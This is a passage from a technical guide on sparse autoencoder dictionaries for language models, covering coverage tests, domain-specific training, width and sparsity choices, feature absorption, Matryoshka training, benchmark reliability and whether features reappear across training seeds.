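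Good reconstruction on a specialised text is also weak evidence of coverage. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests Gemma Scope 2 on MedGemma-4B, Google's medical model, with 100 medical and 100 general prompts. FVU was 0.28% on the medical prompts and 0.26% on the general ones. Both figures are suspiciously low, possibly because a few massive activations account for most of the variance. One of the Gemma 3 1B dictionaries discussed earlier had an FVU of 6%. Even when FVU is reliable, it averages over everything in the text, including grammar and punctuation, so it would hardly change if the dictionary didn't cover a particular disease.

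Kazei found a feature for refusal openings in a Qwen-Scope dictionary that explained only 50% of the variance on the test questions. Kazei also looked for a feature that marks made-up answers, but found only features for topics, phrasing and formatting. As Kazei notes, a feature missing from one dictionary at one site doesn't mean the model has no such signal.

### Dictionaries for a single field

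A field's concepts appear more often in text from that field than in general text. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained JumpReLU dictionaries on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. Gemma Scope's dictionaries were trained on at least 4 billion tokens of general text. The medical dictionaries explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope's across the range of L0 values. Their remaining error was also harder to predict linearly from the activation, which suggests that they missed fewer concepts of the kind an SAE can represent.

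Their features were also more specific. O'Neill and colleagues list features for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and the hair cells of the ear. Their list for Gemma Scope includes a medical imaging feature, but also features for the word "often", for forms of "get" and for the articles "a" and "an". The labels on both lists scored above 0.9 out of 1 for how well they predicted when a feature fires. So high label scores show that a dictionary's features are easy to describe, but a dictionary can have them even if few of its features are about medicine.

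The opposite risk is that the training text is too narrow. About 94% of O'Neill and colleagues' examples come from one collection of entrance exam questions, and they put every example in the same format. A hospital that used their dictionary to monitor a model's summaries of doctors' notes would be applying it to very different text.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) ran into this problem with physics in *Decoding Dark Matter*. They used 9,200 tokens of physics papers to find 13.9 million tokens of related web text, then trained an existing Gemma 2B dictionary further on that text. The resulting features covered more of the rare words in physics papers than the features of a dictionary they trained further on the whole web collection. But when they also trained repeatedly on the small starting set, results improved on physics papers and got worse on physics questions written as instructions.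 They think the dictionary had begun to fit the layout of the papers.

The method of finding related text also mattered. Searching by shared words gave reasonable results on physics papers but poor ones on the instructions, while searching by similar meaning worked better on both. For someone choosing a specialised dictionary, the kind of document may matter as much as the subject.

### Training on the model's own output

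Text from outside can also contain material that the model handles badly, and a dictionary may learn features that reflect the text more than the model. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *FaithfulSAE* by training dictionaries on text written by the model under study. They gave each model only the start token and let it generate text, collecting about 100 million tokens for most models. They then compared the resulting TopK dictionaries with ones trained on the Pile and FineWeb. The seonglae dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B mentioned earlier come from this project.

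To measure spurious features, they fed each model random sequences of tokens and computed

fake feature ratio = features that fire on more than 10% of the random input ÷ all features

The share of spurious features was lower for the self-generated text than for either web collection in five of seven models. The exceptions were the two Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile. But the differences were small. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 0.42% for self-generated text, 0.53% for the Pile and 0.55% for FineWeb, or about 68, 88 and 90 spurious features in a dictionary of 16,384.

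The ratio also identifies only the spurious features that fire on almost any input. A feature that responds to the page layout of one website would probably not fire on random tokens, so it would count as genuine.

Cho and colleagues next trained classifiers on the reconstructed activations for three tasks in six models. Dictionaries trained on self-generated text gave the best accuracy in 12 of the 18 cases, but average accuracy across all 18 was 81.0% with self-generated text, 80.9% with FineWeb and 80.8% with the Pile. In Pythia 2.8B, dictionaries from two seeds shared 29% of their features when trained on self-generated text and 13% to 22% when trained on collections of instructions. Self-generated text usually gave slightly fewer shared features than web text.

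Any advantage of training a dictionary on the model's own text is too small to justify rejecting one trained on web text. The model's own text can also have the same gaps as web text. For example, a base model that writes freely from a start token probably produces few refusals, and Cho and colleagues tested no instruct models.

### Text compared with other settings

*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compares the effects of several training choices in GPT-2 small. The table shows how many of one dictionary's features had a close match in another when the two differed in only one respect.

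| What differed | Features with a match |
|---|---|
| Training text | 6–29% |
| Sparsity (16, 32 or 64 active features) | 33–56% |
| Activation function | 43–60% |
| Seed, at 12,288 features | 55–56% |
| Width, looking for the smaller dictionary's features in the larger | 73–89% |

The lowest figures for text come from comparisons with TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories. The highest, 29%, is for the Pile and RedPajama, both broad collections with a lot of web text. So two dictionaries can both be recorded as trained on "general web text" and still have mostly different features.

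These figures come from one small, old model. Several features could also share the same match, which makes all the percentages too high. The amount of text matters as well. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that learning reproducible features takes much more data than achieving good reconstruction.

### A coverage test

The method Kissane and colleagues used for refusals works for any concept a user can demonstrate in pairs of prompts. It needs no training, and 64 pairs were enough for their study.

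The first step is to write pairs that differ in the concept and as little else as possible. For insecure code, each pair could be the same function with and without a vulnerability. The user runs the model on both groups and saves the activations at the dictionary's site, at the token where the concept should be present. Then

r = mean of h with the concept − mean of h without it

r̂ = mean of ĥ with the concept − mean of ĥ without it

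relative error = ‖r − r̂‖² ÷ ‖r‖²

A relative error near 0 means the dictionary preserves the difference. The cosine similarity between r and r̂ shows whether r̂ has the right direction, even if its length is wrong.

The next step is to count features. The decoder's constant cancels in the subtraction, so r̂ is a sum of decoder directions, each multiplied by

c_i = mean of f_i with the concept − mean of f_i without it

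The user rescales every decoder direction to length 1, adjusts the feature values to match, and ranks the features by the absolute value of c_i. For each k = 1, 2, 4, ..., 64, linear regression then finds the combination of the top k directions closest to r. This gives a curve of error against the number of features.

Suppose r is (3, 4). The toy dictionary from the first section has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and 5 times that direction is r, so one feature gives zero error. Without that feature, the best single choice is (0, 1), which leaves an error of 9 ÷ 25, or 36%. Adding (1, 0) brings the error down to zero, so the dictionary can still represent the concept without having a feature for it.

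Three controls make the curve easier to interpret. The first is to choose the features and fit the regression on half the pairs, then measure the error against r from the other half. If the two halves give very different values of r, there are too few pairs. The second is to compare the features with random directions, k of which capture about k ÷ n of the squared length of any vector with n numbers. In Gemma 2 2B, 64 random directions would capture about 3%, so the 26% that Galichin and colleagues' features captured was far above chance. The third is to run the same test on a concept that the dictionary almost certainly covers, such as the difference between French and English versions of the same sentences, to see what a good curve looks like.

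| Error with all features | Features needed to get close to it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | One or a few | The concept has its own feature or a small group of them |
| Low | Dozens | The concept is spread out, and no single feature will track it well |
| High | One or a few, which also fire on broader topics | The dictionary has only a coarse version of the concept |
| High | Dozens, with no clear connection to the concept | The dictionary probably lacks the concept |

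The result depends on how well the pairs isolate the concept. All the questions that Kazei's model refused were about events after its training cutoff, so the difference between its average activations on refused and wrongly answered questions mixed refusal with words such as "current" and "present". The feature that triggered refusal openings had a cosine similarity of at most 0.27 with that difference, so a user who looked only for features close to r could have overlooked it. Ranking features by how well each one separates the two groups is also useful. Kazei's feature fired on every refusal but also on 49% of the wrong answers, so it would still have been a poor detector of refusal.

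The pairs should also resemble the text the user will steer or monitor, because a feature that separates the two texts in each pair may fail on other kinds of text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) reports mixed results when SAE features are used to detect a concept in new domains. Once the activations are saved, testing every other dictionary released for the same site takes only a few more minutes.

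## Choosing among the widths and sparsity settings on offer

A suite often has many dictionaries for the same site that differ only in width and L0. Wider dictionaries nearly always have lower reconstruction error. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied a series for GPT-2 small in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, and the squared error fell from 2.72 with 768 features to 1.14 with 98,304, while L0 stayed between 35 and 44. The features also changed with width, so the dictionary with the lowest error may not have the best feature for the user's concept.

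### Feature splitting

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a clear case of splitting, in which narrow features replace a broad one, among Gemma Scope features that detect the first letter of a word. In a 16k-wide dictionary for layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, feature 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and feature 7657 on tokens that start with a capital "L".

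If 80% of the L tokens in some text are lowercase, a monitor that reads only feature 7112 will catch at most 80% of them, however low its threshold. Flagging a token when either feature fires fixes this. Splitting is therefore fairly harmless as long as the user finds all the resulting features.

To find splits, Chanin and colleagues train a classifier on the single best feature, then on the best two, and so on. They score each classifier by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that are correct) with recall (the share of correct tokens that are flagged). They count a split whenever adding a feature raises F1 by more than 0.03. The second feature helped a lot for L, but extra features made almost no difference for N.

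### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature seems to track its concept, failing only where a more specific feature fires in its place. The earlier "short" example comes from Chanin and colleagues.

A small example shows why training favours this. Suppose the direction (1, 0) represents "starts with S" and (0, 1) represents the word "short". The word "snake" has the activation (1, 0), and "short", which also starts with S, has (1, 1). Suppose also that 25% of tokens start with S and 5% are "short".

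| | Separate features | Absorbing features |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) |
| Code for "snake" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code for "short" | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| L0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average L1 penalty | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every token perfectly, but the absorbing one activates fewer features, so a sparsity penalty favours it. Its first feature needs an encoder direction such as (1, −1), which gives "snake" a score of 1 and "short" a score of 0. The decoder direction is still exactly "starts with S", so steering with this feature would work well, but a monitor that reads it would miss every "short".

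Chanin and colleagues trained small SAEs on artificial data with the same two frequencies. The SAE learned each concept correctly when the two occurred independently, but it learned the absorbing solution when the rarer concept occurred only together with the more common one.

They then looked for the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations and took the feature whose encoder direction was closest to it. In a 16k-wide dictionary for layer 3 with an L0 of 59, feature 6510 detects words that start with S with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Feature 1085, which fires on forms of the word "short", fires instead. Its cosine similarity to the probe direction is 0.12, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly as feature 6510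 does on other words, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

To check that the model uses this part of feature 1085, they set the feature to zero and measured how much the model's preference for the correct first letter changed. The effect was far larger than for any other feature. When they repeated the test after removing the part of feature 1085 that lies along the probe direction, the effect almost disappeared.

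Across a whole dictionary, they measured

absorption rate = tokens on which another feature has absorbed the letter ÷ tokens the probe classifies correctly

A token counts as absorbed if none of the letter's own features activate and one other feature, partly aligned with the probe, clearly has the largest effect on the spelling. Among Gemma Scope's 16k and 65k dictionaries, the wider and sparser ones had higher absorption rates. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of released ones and some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

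The absorption rate is probably an underestimate, since it leaves out cases where the main feature fires weakly or several features share the absorption. But first letters may be unusually prone to absorption, because any feature for a common word can absorb that word's first letter. The results don't show how often a feature for deception or insecure code would have the same problem. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where attention has already copied the letter to a later token.

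A user can't detect absorption from a feature's top-activating texts, because it occurs on examples where the feature doesn't fire. Finding those requires labelled examples of the concept. The ones the feature misses may share something, such as a particular word. If another feature fires on most of these missed examples and its decoder direction is positively aligned with the concept's direction, absorption is likely, and the user can add that feature to the monitor.

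### Is there a correct width?

Leask and colleagues argue that a wider dictionary does more than split existing features, so width does not just set the level of detail. They also argue that dictionaries do not settle on one final list of concepts as they get wider, so the widest is not automatically the best choice. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones), and they tested whether SAE features are complete and atomic.

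Stitching tests whether a narrow dictionary is complete by adding features to it from a wider one. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the narrow dictionary reconstructs it as (3, 0), with a squared error of 16. Adding a feature that contributes (0, 4) reduces the error to 0, so the feature supplies information the narrow dictionary lacked. If the added feature instead contributes another (3, 0), the reconstruction becomes (6, 0) and the error rises to 25, because the feature duplicates information the narrow dictionary already had.

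One comparison used GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 features. In the wider dictionary, 657 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the narrower one, and adding these features to the narrower dictionary tended to reduce its reconstruction error. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". On text where it fires, the narrower dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 for the wider one. Some of the 657 may lack a match because of the random seed, since two GPT-2 dictionaries of equal width also leave many features unmatched, but the drop in error shows that these features add information.

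The other features in the wider dictionary resembled ones in the narrower dictionary, and some resembled several at once. Leask and colleagues explain this using an example of coloured shapes. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six features, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active features to describe a blue square. A dictionary of nine features can have one for each combination, so only one needs to be active. The wider dictionary is sparser, but it has no feature for "blue".

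"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether features are atomic by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four to describe each direction. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

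The evidence that features are not atomic is weaker than the evidence that they are not complete. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. It also had to represent 49,152 directions with 2,304 parts, so it would tend to find shared parts whether or not GPT-2 uses them separately. The overlap affects steering in either case, because adding the Einstein direction also pushes the activation some way towards "scientist" and "Germany".

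Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that works best for the task.

### Dictionary width and unlearning

Unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model without harming the rest, is a task where width seems to matter a lot. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, fine-tuned four models on TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented authors. They trained ReLU dictionaries of five widths at every layer. To make a model forget one author, they suppressed the 50 to 500 features that fired most strongly on that author compared with the others. They measured

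selectivity = rise in loss on the facts to forget ÷ rise in loss on the facts to keep

A selectivity of 1 means the method does equal damage to both.

| Model | 4K features | 16K features | 64K features | 4K → 64K, calculated from medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.17 | 2.03 | 2.2 → 1.8 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 2.62 | 3.48 | 2.5 → 2.4 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 4.32 | 5.52 | 1.6 → 5.0 |
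| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 4.35 | 6.06 | 2.7 → 5.6 |

Wider dictionaries helped in the two largest models but not in GPT-2 Small. A few extreme results probably caused the apparent gain in GPT-2 Medium, because it disappears in the last column, which uses median values of perplexity, another measure of how badly a model predicts text.

A wider dictionary can be more selective and still do more damage. In Llama, the rise in perplexity on the facts to keep grew from 3.0 with the narrowest dictionary to 23.8 with the widest. Selectivity improved because the rise on the facts to forget grew even more, from 8.2 to 132.7. Someone who can tolerate only a little damage would have to compare the widths at equal damage, perhaps by suppressing features less strongly in the wider dictionary.

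Hatua and colleagues think wider dictionaries help by separating the features for different authors. The overlap between features active on the author to be forgotten and features active on the other authors fell from 0.90 to 0.80 in GPT-2 Large and from 0.94 to 0.33 in Llama, but stayed at about 0.96 in GPT-2 Small.

The wider dictionaries may have worked better because they were less sparse, rather than because they were wider. For the GPT-2 models, the sparsity penalty's weight was 16 times smaller at 64K features than at 4K. For Llama, the weight was fixed, but the penalty was apparently averaged over all features, which also weakens the pressure on each one as the dictionary grows. The paper doesn't report L0, so this explanation can't be ruled out. The dictionaries were also trained on TOFU itself, so the best width for a dictionary trained on billions of tokens of general text could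 be quite different.

### When L0 is too low

People often choose L0 by trading simpler codes (lower L0) against better reconstruction (higher L0). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 also has a correct value, and that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong features.

Their simplest example has two concepts, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Concept 1 occurs alone in 40% of inputs, both concepts occur together in another 40%, and the remaining 20% contain neither. The SAE can use only one feature per input. The last row of the table is an addition to their example.

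| Decoder directions | Error on (1, 0) | Error on (1, 1) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| (0.83, 0.55) and (0, 1) | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct dictionary has the highest error, because with one feature it can describe only half of (1, 1). Mixing some of concept 2 into the first feature reduces the error by more than half. The dictionary in the last row, which is the absorbing dictionary from the "short" example, has an even lower error. Here concept 2 never occurs without concept 1, just as "short" never occurs without "starts with S".

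Mixing doesn't require such a strict relationship. If a correct feature (1, 0) is tilted slightly, to (1, 0.1) rescaled to length 1, the error falls from 1 to 0.80 on inputs that contain both concepts, where only this feature can fire, and rises from 0 to 0.01 on inputs that contain only concept 1. In general, a small tilt ε reduces the error by about 2ε on inputs with both concepts and raises it by about ε² on the others, so some tilt always reduces the average error unless the two concepts never occur together. Training will therefore move away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

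Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this with five concepts, each present in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. Concept 0 was positively correlated with the other four, which were not correlated with each other. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. When they started another SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, the features for concepts 1 to 4 each picked up a positive amount of concept 0. When they made the correlations negative, the features picked up a negative amount instead.

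With no correlation, the features didn't mix at all, although the argument about small tilts predicts that they would. This is probably because the argument leaves out biases. A trained SAE can put each concept's average into its decoder bias, leaving only correlations to exploit.

The negative case could be a serious problem for steering. Most pairs of concepts in language rarely occur together, so a feature for French poetry might contain small negative amounts of many unrelated concepts. Steering with it would push the model away from all of them at once, toward activations that ordinary text may never produce. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this partly explains why steering with SAEs often disappoints, but they didn't test it.

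### When L0 is too high

An L0 above the true value causes a different problem, the one seen in the earlier example of massive activations. When the SAE can use more features than an activation has concepts, many combinations of features reconstruct the activation equally well.

In a larger test with 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 18 mixed some concepts but still learned many correctly. With an L0 of 5, every feature was wrong to some degree, yet the SAE's squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the 50 true concepts limited to the same L0. Someone who compared the two by reconstruction at equal sparsity would have rejected the correct dictionary.

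Starting training with too low an L0 also causes errors that are hard to fix later. When L0 started at 2 and rose gradually to the correct value of 11, many features stayed wrong, but the SAE recovered when L0 started at 20 and fell to 11. A user probably can't fix an overly sparse dictionary by lowering its thresholds, since that changes which features fire but not the directions the SAE learned.

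### The L0 of released dictionaries

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from how much the decoder directions overlap:

c_dec = average of |cosine similarity of d_i and d_j| over all pairs of features

If many features contain some of the same concept, their directions become more similar and c_dec rises. In the experiments with 50 concepts, c_dec was lowest at the true L0. It won't reach zero in a real model, because even random directions overlap a little. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.017.

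One study trained dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with L0 values from about 10 to several thousand. The best L0 according to c_dec was around 200 to 250, and classifiers restricted to 16 features also did best in roughly this range. Most of the released dictionaries the study found on Neuronpedia had an L0 below 100. The medium setting that Google recommends for Gemma Scope 2, an L0 of 30 to 60, is also below the 200 to 250 range, though that estimate comes from an older model.

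Someone with a borrowed suite can compute c_dec for each dictionary at a site from the weights alone, but the values are comparable only between dictionaries of the same width and design. A sharp rise in c_dec towards the sparser dictionaries suggests that their L0 is too low. The measure is less useful for finding the best L0, because the curve can be nearly flat over a wide range, as it was at layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B. If every dictionary in the suite is too sparse, the user also can't see the L0 at which c_dec levels off.

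Even a single dictionary may have no one correct L0. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some features had become cleaner while others had become more mixed, probably because different features need different thresholds. The best L0 also depends on width. In the data with 50 concepts, an SAE with 25 features did best at an L0 of about 7.6 instead of 11, since it had fewer concepts to describe. A higher L0 is therefore worth considering when moving to a wider dictionary.

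The evidence on detecting a word's first letter favours much lower L0 values. Chanin and colleagues got the best F1 at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half, though no dictionary did as well as the linear probe. Features in sparser dictionaries were precise but missed many words, while those in denser ones caught more words and raised more false alarms.

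These results may differ because the first-letter test uses a single feature and the other test combines 16. A classifier with 16 features can correct one feature's false alarms using the others. A monitor that relies on one feature lacks this correction, so it may need a sparser dictionary.

### What the benchmarks favour

Karvonen and colleagues compared L0 values on a wider range of tasks in SAEBench. They trained over 200 dictionaries of seven designs, with widths from 4k to 65k and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. No L0 value was best for every task, and they suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise.

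Some of their tests are more reliable than others. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the same dictionaries repeatedly with different random seeds, tracked how the scores changed during training, and checked some of the tests on artificial data with known features. The table combines the two sets of results.

| Test | L0 that tends to do best | Result of the audit |
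|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of labels | Low | Little noise; not checked against known features |
| Classifying text with a few features | Moderate | Follows the quality of known features fairly well |
| RAVEL: changing one fact without changing related ones | High, often above 400 | Little noise in the combined score; not checked against known features |
| Absorption | High | Not audited |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR): removing a bias from a classifier | Moderate | Failed |
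| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP): disabling one classifier without harming others | High, often above 400 | Failed |

On artificial data, a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When Chanin removed 500 features at a time, dictionaries scored lower on both SCR and TPP the longer they trained. A user should therefore ignore claims about the best width, L0 or design that rest only on these two tests.

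Even the better tests can't distinguish similar dictionaries after a single run. For one Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin calculated how much two single-run scores must differ before the difference is unlikely to be noise. For classifiers that use one feature, the threshold was 0.035 with SAEBench's original five datasets and 0.004 with a newer version that has 113. If two dictionaries score 0.72 and 0.74 on the original version, the 0.02 difference gives the user no good reason to prefer either.

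SAEBench also shows that better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better features. At L0 below 100, BatchTopK reconstructed best, and the Matryoshka SAE, a newer design, came fifth out of seven. Yet it did best on five of the eight measures. Two of those five are SCR and TPP, so its advantage is smaller than it looked, but it also led on absorption, RAVEL and classification. ReLU was worst at reconstruction, but wide ReLU dictionaries with an L0 above 200 were the best at classifying text with one feature.

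*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found a more extreme case on artificial data. SAEs that choose their features by matching pursuit, a more flexible procedure, reconstructed the data better by exploiting accidental overlaps between concepts, without learning the concepts themselves.

### Matryoshka dictionaries

Matryoshka training is the most direct attempt to make wide dictionaries safe to use. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, divide the dictionary into nested groups, like Russian dolls. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 features have to reconstruct the activation alone, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The reconstruction loss is the sum of the errors at each level:

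loss = Σ ‖h − ĥ_m‖², where ĥ_m uses only the first m features

In the "short" example, suppose the first group contains only the "starts with S" feature and the second group adds the "short" feature. If the "starts with S" feature doesn't fire on "short", the first group reconstructs (1, 1) as (0, 0), with an error of 2. If it fires with a value of 1, the error falls to 1. The "short" feature can't reduce the first group's error, so training favors keeping the "starts with S" feature active.

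On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40, the effect was large.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average number of features per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The same difference appeared in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary with 300 features had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an ordinary dictionary with 1,000 features, "Lily" had its own feature, and the feature for female words no longer fired on it. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 features also had a feature for "Lily", but its feature for female names still fired on "Lily" too.

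Matryoshka training weakens one of the main arguments against wide dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption got worse with width in every other design they tested, but only slightly worse in Matryoshka dictionaries. Matryoshka dictionaries reconstruct slightly less accurately, and training one with five groups takes about 50% longer, though the extra training time doesn't affect someone who downloads the finished dictionary.

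The Matryoshka loss protects general features in early groups from specific features in later ones, but it doesn't stop one feature from absorbing another in the same group, and the last group in Bussmann and colleagues' dictionary has almost 35,000 features.

The small first group may also mix concepts. In the "short" example, the best single direction for the first level is about (0.97, 0.23) rather than (1, 0), because including a little of "short" reduces the error on that word. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw this mixing in their SAEs with 25 features for 50 concepts, even at the best L0. Matryoshka training doesn't correct a poor L0 either, and in SAEBench its advantage often disappeared above an L0 of 200.

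Gemma Scope 2 was trained with a Matryoshka loss, so its users have less reason to avoid the wide dictionaries. A user looking for a general concept should start with the low-numbered features.

### Comparing four dictionaries

No width or L0 is right for every task, so it is safest to repeat an analysis with two widths and two L0 values. All four dictionaries describe the same activations from the same model, so differences in the results can't come from the model.

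The dictionaries should come from the same suite and site. The widths should differ by a factor of at least four, such as 16k and 65k, and the L0 values by a factor of two or three. The analysis then has to be the same each time:

1. Use the same examples, divided into one half for choosing features and one half for measuring the result.
2. Search for features afresh in each dictionary, because feature 6510 in one has nothing to do with feature 6510 in another.
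3. Record the result with the single best feature and with a small set, such as the best four.
4. For steering, tune the strength separately for each dictionary and compare them at an equal amount of damage to ordinary text.

Suppose someone wants to monitor for insecure code and sets each monitor's threshold to give the same rate of false alarms. The recall might look like this:

| | L0 of about 50 | L0 of about 150 |
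|---|---|---|
| 16k, best feature | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 16k, best four features | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 65k, best feature | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| 65k, best four features | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Together, the results show that the model represents insecure code, and that the wide, sparse dictionary spreads this information over several features. A user who tried only that dictionary might conclude that the model represents insecure code poorly. A few features detect insecure code in all four dictionaries, but whether one feature is enough depends on the dictionary.

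| What changes | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| One feature misses more cases in the wider dictionary, but a small set does not | Splitting or absorption | Monitor the set, and look at what the single feature misses |
| The feature responds to related concepts only at the lower L0 | The SAE merged correlated concepts | Use the higher L0 |
| The feature fires on much unrelated text only at the higher L0 | L0 is too high for this feature | Use the lower L0, or raise the monitor's threshold |
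| Only the wider dictionary has a feature for the concept | The narrower one has no room for it | Use the wider one, and test it on new examples |
| Steering has different side effects in each dictionary | The decoder directions contain different mixtures of concepts | Don't attribute the side effects to the concept itself |

Some suites, such as Llama Scope with its single L0, don't allow the full comparison, but a user can still compare the dictionaries they include.

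Agreement between the four is useful but limited evidence, because they usually share the same training text and could all have the same gap in coverage. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because a conclusion that holds at one width or L0 and fails at another depends on the dictionary. Anyone who reports such a conclusion should include the width and L0.

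## Checking whether a feature would appear in another training run

Two dictionaries trained on the same model and text, with the same width and L0, can still contain different features if their seeds differ. If a feature appears under only one seed, a finding that depends on it will probably not replicate when someone else trains a dictionary. Most suites come with a single seed, so their users have to look for a second dictionary to compare with.

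### Comparing two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that shuffling a dictionary's features changes only their index numbers. Researchers therefore compare two runs by their features' directions rather than their index numbers, usually with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

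Comparing the dictionaries from two training runs requires a rule for pairing their features. Nearest matching pairs each feature in one dictionary with the most similar feature in the other, so several features can end up with the same partner. One-to-one matching allows each feature only one partner and uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity.

Suppose dictionaries A and B have three features each, and their decoder directions have these similarities:

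| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

With a threshold of 0.7, nearest matching finds a counterpart for all three features of A, since A1 and A2 can both match B1. Starting from B, it finds counterparts for only two features, because nothing in A is close to B2. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3. A2 and B2 have a similarity of only 0.40, so only two of the three pairs pass the threshold.

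Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. They match the encoder directions separately and count a feature as shared only if both matchings pair it with the same feature and both similarities are at least 0.7. If the encoder similarity were 0.85 for A1 and B1 but 0.60 for A3 and B3, only one pair would count. Depending on the rule, A shares a third, two thirds or all of its features with B.

The threshold of 0.7 is a convention. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, says in a post on the same study that this threshold excludes over 99% of the features whose encoder and decoder matchings disagree. Features that pass it can still differ considerably. At a cosine similarity of 0.7, about half of each direction's squared length is orthogonal to the other, so steering with two "matching" features could have noticeably different side effects.

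The choice between nearest and one-to-one matching matters less on real dictionaries than in the example. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two rules gave sets of matched features with an overlap of 0.978 out of 1. Nearest matching also takes far less time and memory. EleutherAI needed 8 hours and more than 300 GB of memory to run the Hungarian algorithm on dictionaries with 131,000 features.

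Some similarity arises by chance. Among 16,384 random directions, the one closest to a given direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.14 in GPT-2's 768 dimensions and 0.08 in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304. Chance will therefore almost never produce a match at 0.7, but it can make an average similarity look high. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports an average of 0.73 for a small model with 128 dimensions, which is 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. The random value therefore works out to about 0.30.

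Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, because real activations are not spread evenly in all directions. Gerasimov and colleagues used a harder baseline by training dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Far fewer features reappeared between seeds than with the real GPT-2. Labels for the random model's features could still score highly, so label scores alone would not have exposed the problem.

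### How many features reappear

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK dictionaries with 32,768 features on an MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. By their strict rule, the two shared 42% of their features. EleutherAI's post gives 53% for what appears to be the same experiment, so the figure is uncertain by about ten points. In a dictionary with 131,000 features trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared.

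Comparing a dictionary with those from more training runs reveals counterparts for more of its features, but the number grows slowly. With nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one dictionary still had no counterpart in the other eight. The best-fitting curve for this unmatched share levels off above zero, which suggests that some features would never reappear however many dictionaries one trained.

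In Pythia-160M, the overlap was lower for wider dictionaries and for those with more active features per token, and higher with longer training. In GPT-2, dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Overlap varied little across the middle layers but was lower in the early layers and the last one.

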